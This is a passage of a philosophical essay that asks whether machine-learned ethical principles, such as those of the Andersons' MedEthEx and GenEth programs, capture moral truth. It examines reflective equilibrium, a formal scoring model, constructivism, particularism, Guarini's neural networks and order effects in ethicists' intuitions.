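The fourth test shows that Rawls already treated judgements as revisable in 1951. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made revision more central and allowed it to go further. Where a principle might earlier have overturned "a subclass" of the considered judgements, Rawls now allowed that someone's whole sense of justice might shift radically. Even the firmest convictions were only "provisional fixed points", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises.

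Rawls also widened the set of judgements to include convictions at every level of generality, so an ethicist can now start from "health workers should not deceive patients" as well as from a verdict about one patient. Imaginary cases, which the 1951 procedure excluded, became a standard source of arguments for and against principles.

The method also changed from using the judgments of a class of judges to using those of a single person. In Rawls's early version of reflective equilibrium, as in that of the American philosopher Norman Daniels, a philosopher works out her own views. This makes revision easier to describe, because she can change her own judgments but not other people's. But it loses the benefit of the first test in 1951, that individual quirks cancel out across many judges.

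Philosophers still disagree about how much weight an ethicist should give her initial judgements. Catherine Elgin thinks there is a presumption in their favour, because a set of beliefs can be made to cohere just by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives them no priority. On his account, someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche might undergo a moral conversion and keep almost nothing of her earlier outlook.

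### Wide equilibrium and independent support

A narrow equilibrium only makes an ethicist's initial judgements more consistent. Daniels explained in 1979 that a wide equilibrium could do more, because it brings three sets of beliefs into agreement: considered judgements, moral principles, and background theories that bear on the choice between principles.

For refusals of treatment, the background theories might include psychological findings about depression and a view of what medicine is for. Suppose the ethicist's principle protects the refusals of resigned patients, but research shows that such resignation usually goes away with treatment and that patients then regret having refused. She would then have a reason to reconsider the principle, even if it fits every verdict she has given.

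Such theories help only if they have some support of their own. Suppose she defends the rule of accepting every fully autonomous refusal with the theory that religious convictions are part of a person's identity, but she believes the theory only because accepting the religious patient's refusal seems right. The theory then adds nothing, because it rests on a verdict she has already counted in the rule's favour. Daniels's *independence constraint* rules this out by requiring background theories to support a principle on grounds that are to some degree independent of the judgements the principle already fits.

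Daniels wanted this constraint partly to detect accidental generalisations. For example, a rule of accepting a refusal whenever the patient has asked for a chaplain might fit many verdicts by luck. A theory of autonomy would expose the rule, since asking for a chaplain is not what makes a decision autonomous. DePaul suggests that an ethicist could expose such rules just by considering enough cases. She could expose this one by thinking of a confused patient who asked for a chaplain, but a theory of autonomy might be what leads her to that case.

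### How much of the method do the Andersons' programs carry out?

MedEthEx carries out the explication stage of the 1951 procedure for a small range of cases. It takes the verdicts as given and adjusts only the principle, so the result is at best a narrow, one-sided equilibrium.

The other three tests are largely missing. The Andersons believe nobody had stated their rule before, which makes it a good candidate for the second test, since ethicists could now discuss it and see whether they accept it. But finding a rule implicit in people's verdicts doesn't show that they accept it. The third test requires disputed cases, which the Andersons deliberately leave out. The fourth, in which a principle has to override a considered judgement, is impossible in MedEthEx.

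GenEth comes closer to reflective equilibrium because the ethicist can revise her judgments by withdrawing one of two contradictory verdicts. But this happens only when no principle could fit all her verdicts as she has described them. If a new verdict conflicts only with the principle learned so far, the program rewrites the principle without checking whether the verdict might be mistaken.

Under the learned rule, the worker should try again when the patient refuses the rash cream because of untrue rumours. An ethicist who thinks the worker should let it go might reconsider after seeing the rule, since a false rumour is a poor reason to get a rash and another short conversation would burden the patient very little. Or she might decide that the rule is too fussy. Someone following Rawls's method would consider both possibilities. MedEthEx would record her first answer as another training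 case and rewrite its clauses to match.

The program also lacks background theories. The ethicist may have a theory of autonomy in mind when she scores a refusal as fully autonomous, but the program receives only the score. If she later changed her theory, she would have to rescore the cases.

A program could fix some of this by showing the ethicist each conflict between a verdict and the principle, along with the other verdicts she would have to change to restore agreement. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, principles and theories affect the equilibrium only if the person doing the reflecting finds them convincing. A program that changed her verdicts without convincing her would therefore not bring her into equilibrium.

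### A formula for equilibrium

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium as fitting and adjusting are vague, and some critics doubt that they describe a definite method. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond with a model simple enough to run on a computer.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. *N* is the number of pairs of a sentence and its negation. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts, and C₀ is the set she started with. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict each other less directly. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of sentences called principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them.

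Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory with a weighted sum:

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The weights α are not negative and add up to 1. The three quantities are:

- *Account*, A, measures how well the theory matches the commitments. A = 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *d* increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but she does not accept.
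- *Systematicity*, S, rewards theories that get a lot out of few principles. S = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- *Faithfulness*, F, measures how far she has kept to her initial commitments. F = 1 − (*e*/*N*)², where *e* increases by 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

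Because of the squares, a first mismatch costs little and each further one costs more.

We can try the formula on the cream. Let the pool contain the learned rule and a verdict on each of six patients: the five in MedEthEx's training cases and the woman with the cream. That makes *N* = 7. The rule implies a verdict on every patient. The ethicist begins with six commitments, which agree with the rule about the first five patients and disagree about the cream. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, which give these scores:

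| What the ethicist does | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the rule and reverses her verdict on the cream | 1 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9980 |
| Adopts the rule and suspends judgement on the cream | 0.9982 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9973 |
| Adopts the rule but keeps her verdict on the cream | 0.9796 | 1 | 1 | 0.9929 |
| Treats her six verdicts as six separate principles | 1 | 0.4898 | 1 | 0.7194 |

She does best to reverse her verdict, and in the model she does so by alternating between two steps. First she picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, which is the rule. Then she picks the commitments that score best with that theory, so she changes her mind about the cream. Another round changes nothing, so she stops.

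Beisbart and colleagues define a reflective equilibrium as a state with the highest possible score in which the theory and the commitments are consistent. It is a *full* equilibrium if the theory also implies all the commitments and nothing else. The ethicist has reached a full equilibrium, and the principle has overruled one of her judgements, as in Rawls's fourth test.

The result depends on the weights. Once she has adopted the rule, keeping the verdict lowers the score by α_A/49 and reversing it lowers the score by α_F/49, so she should reverse it only if account has more weight than faithfulness. If we swap those two weights, then in the best-scoring state she accepts both the rule and the verdict that contradicts it, which the definition doesn't count as an equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They suggest that the method might come with particular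 weights, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might be free to choose them.

The outcome depends at least as much on which principles are in the pool. Suppose we add the rival rule, which gives harm and lost benefit equal weight. It agrees with all six of her initial verdicts, so she can adopt it without changing any of them and score a perfect 1. Whether her judgement about the cream survives therefore depends on whether anyone thought of the rival rule. This is a good reason for Rawls's demand that an ethicist consider every principle that her judgements might plausibly fit.

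The model is cruder than real reflection in several ways. It counts the learned rule, which has four clauses, as one principle, so whoever sets up the pool must exclude principles that are too complicated. It also gives every commitment the same weight, so the ethicist would give up her verdict on a dying man as readily as her verdict on a rash. Beisbart and colleagues say weights would be straightforward to add, but they left them out to keep the model simple.

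### Is the method too conservative?

The American philosopher Richard Brandt made the old objection that reflective equilibrium only makes what people already think more consistent. In the model, the answer to this objection depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* investigates its title question by simulation. It compares a model of reflective equilibrium with two deliberately conservative procedures across 11,250 setups, which combine 225 sets of sentences and arguments, 25 sets of initial commitments and two choices of weights. The first procedure, which Freivogel calls *streamlining*, finds a minimal set of axioms for the initial commitments and then accepts exactly what follows from those axioms. The second keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

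Freivogel's comparison measured how far the result was from the starting point, how often inconsistencies survived, and how simple the axioms behind the final commitments were. In one set of results, the model did worse than the conservative procedures on distance and inconsistency and about as well as streamlining on simplicity. In the other, it did better on all three. The weights that worked well put most of the emphasis on account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative, but his results support only the weaker claim that it need not be. Ethicists also can't tell from these results whether their own informal reflection resembles the weight settings that worked well or those that worked badly.

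Beisbart and colleagues had already checked how often the stepwise process ends at a state with the highest possible score. With 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of runs did, and three quarters of those end states were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These tests used small pools of seven sentences and their negations.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much broader set of simulations with four versions of the model. Its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the size of the pool and the weights, and they decline to draw any general conclusion about how well it performs. They also examine trivial outcomes, in which a person ends up with a single commitment and a theory that consists only of it. The formula gives these outcomes surprisingly high scores.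 If our ethicist dropped everything except her verdict on the cancer patient and made it her whole theory, she would score about 0.949, far more than if she kept all six verdicts as separate principles. Freivogel and Cacean discuss other measures of systematicity that might avoid this problem.

None of these simulations could show that the method leads towards moral truth, because nothing in them represents moral truth. The formula compares commitments only with a theory and with earlier commitments. Our ethicist went from six correct verdicts to five if the worker should drop the matter of the cream, and from five to six if the worker should try again, but her score is 0.9980 either way. Likewise, a simulation can show that someone has moved a long way from her starting point, but not that she has moved in the right direction.

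A different kind of simulation could test whether the method brings commitments closer to the truth. A researcher could stipulate which sentences are true, give simulated ethicists commitments with a known proportion of errors, and count the errors at the end. That would show what kinds of mistake the method can correct, though not whether real ethicists make them.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Critics think the problem is more basic than the choice of weights. Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral claims a person believes more strongly are more credible. If her initial judgements have no credibility, arranging them into a coherent system cannot give them any, and the system may be a fiction. The English philosopher R. M. Hare similarly suspected that considered judgements might be prejudices, and Singer's argument about their evolutionary origins supports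 a similar doubt.

Coherence makes judgements more credible only if they were already better than guesses. Suppose an ethicist realises that her verdicts on the cancer patient and on the man with the facial growth are either both right or both wrong. Suppose also that each verdict, taken alone, had a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that nothing else connected them. The chance that both are right is now 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent, so coherence has made each verdict more credible. But if each had only a 50 per cent chance to begin with, the figure stays at 50 per cent, and if each had a 40 per cent chance, it falls to about 31 per cent.

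In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that someone could use reflective equilibrium flawlessly and still arrive at unreasonable views. A man might be calm, well informed and disinterested, yet confident that morality requires people to kill at random. His belief meets the usual conditions for a considered judgement. He looks for principles that fit it, considers the arguments against them, finds none persuasive, and reaches equilibrium.

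One could exclude him by admitting only judgements that are already justified, but then their justification would come from somewhere other than reflective equilibrium. Most defenders of the method reject this remedy for another reason. They think an ethicist should work out what counts as a justified moral belief as part of the process, while considering all the relevant theories.

They usually reply that critics overlook how much the process can change. Someone who has compared her judgements with rival principles and independent theories can say more for her view than someone with a few scattered and contradictory opinions. This is persuasive about ordinary people, but Kelly and McGrath's killer has made those comparisons too. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions another reply, which likens him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable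 even though she seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison seems right up to a point. The creationist has ignored the fossil evidence, but it is harder to say what the killer has ignored without citing moral judgements that he doesn't share.

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher and one of the method's best-known defenders, accepts part of the point. He says we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that he is justified in accepting the principles he reaches. Scanlon thinks we should look at where that person's reasoning diverged from ours and ask whether he made a worse decision there. This avoids endorsing the killer, but it also means that being in equilibrium is not enough for justification.

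The second, paternalist panel of ethicists is a more realistic problem than the killer. Its members could support their rule with a theory that serious illness impairs judgement, backed by good evidence about pain and fear. The first panel could appeal to evidence that patients know their own values better than doctors do. Each panel might reach an equilibrium with independent support of the kind Daniels asks for.

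### Where the credibility might come from

In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the method, Daniels replies to Brandt that those who treat certain intuitions as directly justified must explain why a special class of beliefs has credentials, but defenders of reflective equilibrium need not. They may hold some judgements very firmly at the start, but they remain willing to revise all of them.

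This answers a demand for secure foundations, but Brandt's worry doesn't depend on that demand. He can agree that every belief is open to revision and still ask why revising beliefs in light of one another should make them credible. Daniels needs some input that doesn't come from the moral judgements in question, and his independence constraint provides it where the background theories are non-moral. Evidence about depression, for example, gets its credibility from psychology and can discredit a principle about resigned patients. But it can't by itself show how much lost benefit justifies questioning a patient's decision, which is what a decision principle is meant to do.

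Defenders could instead draw on Huemer. If phenomenal conservatism is right, considered judgements already have some justification, which coherence can strengthen. Reflective equilibrium is then a good way of weighing intuitions against one another. This fits the modest foundationalist reading of Rawls, on which a judgement guides the equilibrium simply because someone holds it.

Appealing to Huemer makes intuitions the source of justification, and reflective equilibrium only refines them. The defence then depends on whether ethicists' intuitions justify belief in the way Huemer thinks seemings do, and a sceptic who has an undercutting reason against those intuitions can still use it. The view also gives the killer some justification, since random killing seems right to him. Huemer could reply that the rest of us have overwhelming reasons to think the killer is mistaken, but those reasons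 again rely on how things seem to us.

Singer complains that the method becomes close to vacuous once it can take in any criticism as another background theory. An ethicist using wide reflective equilibrium could accept his argument about evolution, discard the judgements it discredits and say that she had followed Rawls all along. Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance or excluding any class from the start. MedEthEx breaks the first rule by treating its training verdicts as correct before the process begins.

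Beisbart and Brun proposed in 2024 that the method aims at understanding. This suits the Andersons' results in one respect. An ethicist who sees their rule may understand for the first time how her verdicts on five patients fit together, and that she has been giving harm and lost benefit different weights. She could gain this understanding even if some of the verdicts were wrong. But if she wants to understand what health workers ought to do, and not just her own outlook, it matters whether the verdicts are right, and Brandt's question applies again.

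Rawls said in 1974 that reflective equilibrium "is, if you wish, a kind of psychology", and that it did not presuppose objective moral truths. He also allowed that one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course her reflection took. This happens in one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples of the formal model, where the same five initial commitments lead to two equally good equilibria whose principles contradict each other. A random choice in the first step decides which one the computer reaches.

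Some defenders, including David Brink and, more tentatively, Daniels, still think the method can provide evidence of objective moral truth. They can point out that a scientist's evidence may also support two theories equally well for a time, even though at most one is true. An ethicist who finds two such equilibria would then have reason to suspend judgement and look for a case or background theory that favours one. On the psychological reading, there may be nothing further to look for. Each equilibrium would be a moral outlook she could settle into, and a program that learned its principle from her would model whichever one she happened to reach.

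## Constructivism and particularism, two views that reject the choice

The choice between modelling ethics and modelling the ethicists' habits depends on the assumptions that moral truth is separate from anything people would accept and that ethics has a general form for a principle to capture. Constructivists reject the first assumption, and particularists reject the second.

### Rawls's fair procedure

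In 1951 Rawls avoided the question of whether moral facts exist. He took it up in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, lectures published in 1980, where he wrote that apart from the procedure of constructing principles of justice "there are no moral facts".

In Rawls's procedure, we imagine people choosing principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their own wealth, talents, religion and aims. Rawls thinks of citizens as free and equal, and the veil reflects this by preventing anyone from favouring herself. Whatever principles people would choose behind the veil are the principles of justice. A fair lottery is similar, since no separate fact about who should have won could make the result wrong.

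Rawls meant the procedure for the basic institutions of a democratic society, but we can try it on refusals of treatment. Suppose people choose a rule without knowing whether they will be doctors or patients, devout or not, clear-headed or depressed. They would probably want the worker to try again with the cancer patient, since any of them might fool themselves in the same way. They would have less reason to choose the paternalist panel's rule, because they might turn out to have a faith that forbids medicines.

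The learned rule might not do well either. It forbids the worker to question a refusal that she believes is fully autonomous. But workers sometimes misjudge autonomy, and questioning a refusal doesn't force treatment on anyone. People behind the veil might prefer an unwelcome conversation to the risk of dying from a curable infection because a worker misjudged them. If so, the rule is wrong about the religious patient, even if it predicts every answer the ethicists give.

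The weak point in Rawls's version is that the procedure already assumes the moral idea that people are free and equal. Rawls took this idea from the culture of modern democracies rather than constructing it, and he thought we should test the whole theory by reflective equilibrium. Someone who rejects the idea, as many defenders of slavery did, has no reason to care what people would choose behind the veil.

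### Street's constructivism

Street calls views like Rawls's *restricted* because they explain some moral truths by taking other values for granted. Her own constructivism covers all truths about what people have reason to do. It also completes her Darwinian argument, since someone who gives up independent truths about value needs another account of what makes a value judgement true.

In Street's view, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from her own *evaluative standpoint*, meaning everything she values, together with the non-evaluative facts. Part of what follows comes from the nature of valuing. If a doctor thinks she must save a patient's sight, and only certain eye drops will save it, she has a reason to give him the drops even if she has never heard of them.

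So a person can be wrong about her own reasons, either because she has the facts wrong or because a judgement doesn't fit the rest of what she values. An ethicist might accept a man's religious refusal because she thinks people should live by convictions they have long held, yet want the worker to press a man from an unfamiliar sect who has held his convictions just as long. If nothing else she values supports treating the two men differently, at least one of her verdicts is wrong by her own standards, even if she never notices.

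A learned principle can therefore be wrong on either version of constructivism. It copies the answers ethicists give now, while the correct answers are those people would accept behind the veil, or those that would survive full reflection on their own values. The test with a thousand new refusals would score the rule as right even when it copied a mistake the panel would correct if someone pointed it out.

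Constructivism also makes the ethicists' expertise more useful. Intuitionists need ethicists to be good at perceiving how much harm outweighs a loss of autonomy, and it is unclear why training would help with that. But if right answers depend on what follows from people's values, as constructivists think, it helps to be good at drawing distinctions and spotting inconsistencies, which ethicists practise all the time.

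### When people start from different values

Street accepts that her view makes the truth about reasons relative. She imagines a Caligula who values torturing people above everything else, knows all the relevant facts and is perfectly consistent. She thinks he would not be mistaken about what he has reason to do, though she also thinks real people are very unlikely to be like him. The intelligent insects in her Darwinian argument could likewise have a principle that is true for them.

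Some constructivists who follow Kant more closely think they can avoid this. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, also value humanity in herself and in others. If she is right, Caligula has made a mistake after all, and full reflection would lead everyone to the same basic morality. Street doubts that this conclusion follows from the bare idea of valuing something.

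Suppose she is right to doubt it, and the rules of the first panel and the paternalist panel would each survive their members' full reflection. Then the two rules don't contradict each other, just as "it's raining" said in Leeds doesn't contradict "it's dry" said in Lisbon. Each panel can still oppose the other, but neither can claim to have discovered something the other missed, which is a real loss. The worker still has to decide whether to press the religious patient or leave him alone.

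How often this would happen is partly an empirical question. The paternalists might find that they would hate to be pressed about their own deepest convictions, and that nothing they value justifies exempting themselves. Douglass argued against slavery in this way, starting from what slaveholders already believed about crime and responsibility. But nobody knows whether all moral disagreements between real people would end this way.

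Street's view also makes it harder to say whose standpoint an expert panel represents. The rule advises a health worker, and on Street's view what she has reason to do depends on her own values, not the ethicists'. The panel's answers are good evidence for her only if she shares the values they rest on or the panel has worked out what follows from hers. On Rawls's view, the panel would have to represent free and equal citizens, many of whom are patients. Ethicists could try to reason as such citizens would, but their knowledge of ethics doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

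A panel may not have a single standpoint. MedEthEx learned from cases on which ethicists agree, but two ethicists can agree on all of those cases and still hold views that imply different verdicts in others. One may think that harm matters more than lost benefit, which fits the learned rule. Another may think they matter equally, which fits the rival rule and implies that the woman who refuses the cream for a mild rash should be left alone. Each rule could be correct for one of the ethicists, but there might be no fact about which is correct for the panel.

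### Reasons that change direction

Particularists doubt that correct verdicts follow a general principle, so they can trust the ethicists' verdicts completely and still distrust a rule learned from them.

Aristotle is a forerunner of particularism. He thought moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that no theory can fully deal with particular cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. The best-known particularist today is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. According to the encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible form of the view allows that there may be some moral principles but denies that good moral thinking depends on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches, and relying on them may lead people into error.

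Dancy argues mainly from the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something. But if a man enjoys tormenting a dog, his pleasure doesn't make the act better and may make it worse. Dancy points out that reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

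Ross would disagree. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that, on the Rossian view, a duty always counts in the same direction, even when a stronger one outweighs it.

The learning programs share Ross's assumption that doing better by a duty never counts against an action. An action that meets a clause's minimums would still meet them if it did better on one of the duties. Anderson and colleagues call this a "commonsense inference." Without it, the training verdicts would settle only the training cases, rather than sixteen of the eighteen cases.

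The assumption is hard to fault for refusals of treatment. If the worker should accept a refusal that will probably kill the patient, it would be very odd if she had to challenge an otherwise identical refusal that would only give him a cough. Dancy can accept this, because his moderate version of holism allows a feature to have a default direction, which other features of a case may reverse or cancel.

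The assumption looks less secure for GenEth's car. In one training case, a driver weaves in and out of her lane with nothing ahead, and the system should take control. Now suppose another driver pulls partly out of his lane to let an ambulance past. Taking control would again improve lane-keeping and reduce the driver's autonomy, so the case may have exactly the same scores, but the system should leave him alone. To a holist, staying in the lane seems to count against an action here.

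### Can finer features restore the regularity?

GenEth would treat the ambulance case as a contradiction and prompt the ethicist for another feature, such as making way for emergency vehicles. The new principle would still count staying in the lane as good, but other features could outweigh it. A generalist, who thinks that moral judgement depends on principles, can defend this by arguing that staying in the lane is valuable only because it usually prevents accidents, and that preventing accidents always counts in an action's favour.

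The same reply works for the sadist if we replace "pleasure" with "pleasure that doesn't come from another's suffering". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Furlan recounts that the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress at first relied on balancing their principles case by case, but later made them more specific so that they would conflict less often.

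So holism alone doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature switches between counting for and against an action. Particularists must also claim that no finite list of conditions would be complete. Furlan defends a claim of this kind, the *uncodifiability thesis*. If it is true, an ethicist using GenEth would have to keep adding features, and no version of the principle would cover every case.

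The added features must also be informative. The survey *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* notes that "murder is always wrong" is trivial if "murder" just means wrongful killing. Similarly, a program can't apply "pleasure counts in favour unless it is a bad sort of pleasure" until someone identifies the bad sorts. Even informative features need interpreting. Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* uses GenEth to illustrate this problem and observes that ethicists who accept the same principle often disagree about what it means. A particularist could say that an ethicist who scores a refusal as "fully autonomous" has already used the kind of judgement that the principle was supposed to replace.

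Nobody has shown that the list of exceptions never ends, and for a narrow enough dilemma it may be short. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, concedes that the Andersons' program found a principle short enough for people to reason with, but notes that its domain was very limited. A particularist could accept the rule for refusals as what Dancy, according to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, calls a "reminder" of the sort of importance a property can have, but she can't accept it as a guarantee that autonomy or harm will matter in the same way in the next case. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, points out that without that guarantee, it is also hard for particularists to explain how anyone learns from imaginary cases, since a feature's importance in the story may not carry over to real life.

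### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a more ambitious reply to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how descriptive information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

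People can apply words like "right" to cases they have never met, although they learned these words from a finite number of examples. If the right acts among those examples had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, she could only memorise them and would have no way to judge new cases. So there must be some pattern in the descriptive features of right acts, and a principle could in theory state it.

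This argument makes the Andersons' project look more promising, but it doesn't support the particular kind of rule their programs learn. A pattern could be extremely complicated, and it could include features that count for an act in some cases and against it in others. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that pleasure sometimes counts against an act, as long as there is a learnable pattern to when it does.

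Some particularists deny that there is such a pattern at the descriptive level. They think morality is *shapeless*, meaning that the acts a moral word applies to may have nothing descriptive in common. For example, cruel acts include whipping a horse and pretending not to recognise an old friend. A person can learn what makes both cruel, but perhaps only if she already cares about being hurt and humiliated. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against the objections of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) similarly argues that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share a "form of life". He doubts that machines could become fully competent, but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality.

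This answer explains how people could learn without a descriptive pattern, but it does not explain what a shared form of life contributes. If a shared form of life only makes certain descriptive similarities stand out, there is a descriptive pattern after all. MedEthEx can avoid this problem because an ethicist who shares our form of life has already decided how autonomous each patient is, so the system never learns from raw descriptions.

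### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network is a set of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the desired answers to the training examples. The network's designers write a rule for adjusting the connections, but they don't write any moral rules.

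Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested this suggestion. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early network trained on 22 short cases about two people, Jack and Jill. In these cases, it is permissible for one to kill the other if doing so saves innocent lives, but not if the killer makes a lot of money from it. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could become biased against men or women if the training cases didn't treat Jack and Jill alike.

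The abstract of Guarini (2006), *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, reports that classifying cases without principles might be possible, but reclassifying them is "more problematic". According to Wallach, the network could not give reasons for its answers, so it could not take part in anything like reflective equilibrium.

In 2013 Guarini published a larger experiment with a network of 57 units, using 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network received each case one phrase at a time, starting with who acts and whether that person kills the other or allows the other to die, followed by the motives and consequences. It kept a record of its previous state, which served as a kind of working memory. It was trained to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Training worked much better when the network had to classify each case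 as it came in rather than only at the end.

Some of these cases resemble an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that someone has connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself at any time in the next nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. After four training cases of each kind, it classified all 33 test cases of each kind in the same way.

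He also looked at the network's 24 *hidden units*, which lie between its input and its answer. Their activity represents each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. The points varied most along a direction that separated permissible from impermissible acts, although nobody had specified which cases were similar. Killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escaping an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

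Unexpectedly, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini suggests that killing counted against the act and escaping the burden counted in its favour in both the hidden units and the answer, but that their relative strengths changed between the two. On the most extreme form of holism, killing-to-escape-a-burden contributes only as an indivisible whole, so it is hard to see why the case would resemble the permissible ones at all.

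He concludes that *contributory standards* describe the network better than this kind of holism. A contributory standard gives the direction in which a feature counts but lets its strength vary from case to case. The learned rule for refusals is similar, because each duty always counts in the same direction but no fixed weights can reproduce the rule from the Andersons' scores.

Guarini also has an argument against Dancy that doesn't need a network. A man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people behind him can save themselves only by killing him. In a second version they can save themselves by wounding him gravely, and in a third just by asking him to make an effort. The killing seems morally more like the wounding than like the request. This is easy to explain if the reason against killing him remains even when saving the others outweighs it, but not if the emergency cancels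 that reason.

The network itself is weaker evidence about ethics. Guarini chose the answers it was trained to give, so its internal structure partly reflects the pattern in those answers. A network with hidden units could also learn from answers in which killing sometimes counted in favour of an act. The experiment therefore shows that one set of verdicts doesn't require strong holism, but not that the same is true of the correct verdicts. Guarini calls the work largely speculative, does not claim that the network is biologically plausible, and acknowledges that a different measure of distance might have given different similarities.

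The experiments support Dancy's claim that a system can sort new cases without applying any stated moral principle. But the network's answers depend only on the phrases it receives and a finite set of connection strengths, so they follow a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. A particularist can reply that a statement of the pattern might be too long for anyone to use. Guarini calls such a principle *unsurveyable*, and for effect he imagines one that fills a thousand volumes. Ethicists couldn't read it, discuss it and decide whether to accept it, though a computer could apply it.

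A pattern that a model finds also may not be the morally relevant one. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a collection of short texts. Their accuracy fell substantially on *contrast sets*, which are altered versions of the examples designed to expose this kind of failure.

Guarini uses the cases "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy" to show another limit of his network. The descriptions share no morally relevant words, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. His network had no input for autonomy, and he thinks it would need new training cases to take account of it. MedEthEx's designers had already made autonomy one of its three duties, so the system didn't have to learn that autonomy matters.

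## How reliable are ethicists' intuitions?

The reliability of a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts depends partly on how well ethicists judge, whatever moral truth turns out to be. There is no agreed list of right answers to check their verdicts against, but philosophers and psychologists have tested whether the verdicts change with morally irrelevant factors.

### What an experiment can show

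Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 ethicists into two groups of 100 and gives both the same description of the man who refuses chemotherapy, but one group reads about another patient first. In that group, 90 say the worker should try again, compared with 60 in the other group.

Whether the worker should try again can't depend on what an ethicist read a minute earlier, so the same answer is right for both groups. If she should try again, 10 + 40 = 50 of the ethicists are wrong. If she should not, 90 + 60 = 150 are wrong. The experiment doesn't show which answer is right, but at least 50 ethicists are wrong either way. Since the groups were otherwise alike, roughly 30 or more in every 100 ethicists would have answered differently in the other group.

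Agreement between the groups would have shown only that reading about the other patient makes no difference. A panel of convinced paternalists might give the same answers however the cases were ordered or worded.

### Changing the order of the cases

The best-known experiments are by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. All three groups judged several pairs of cases, including versions of Greene's two trolley cases, one about diverting the trolley (the switch case) and the other about pushing a man into its path (the push case).

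Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 54 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73 per cent of those who read the push case first. The figures for people outside universities were 53 and 68 per cent. Philosophers with a doctorate and some specialism or competence in ethics were no less affected by the order, at 50 and 75 per cent.

The order matters because people hold firmer opinions about the push than about the switch. Someone who has just condemned the push tends to condemn the switch too, but someone who has just accepted the switch usually still condemns the push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that this pattern is general and that order affects judgements only of acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just judged a different act unacceptable.

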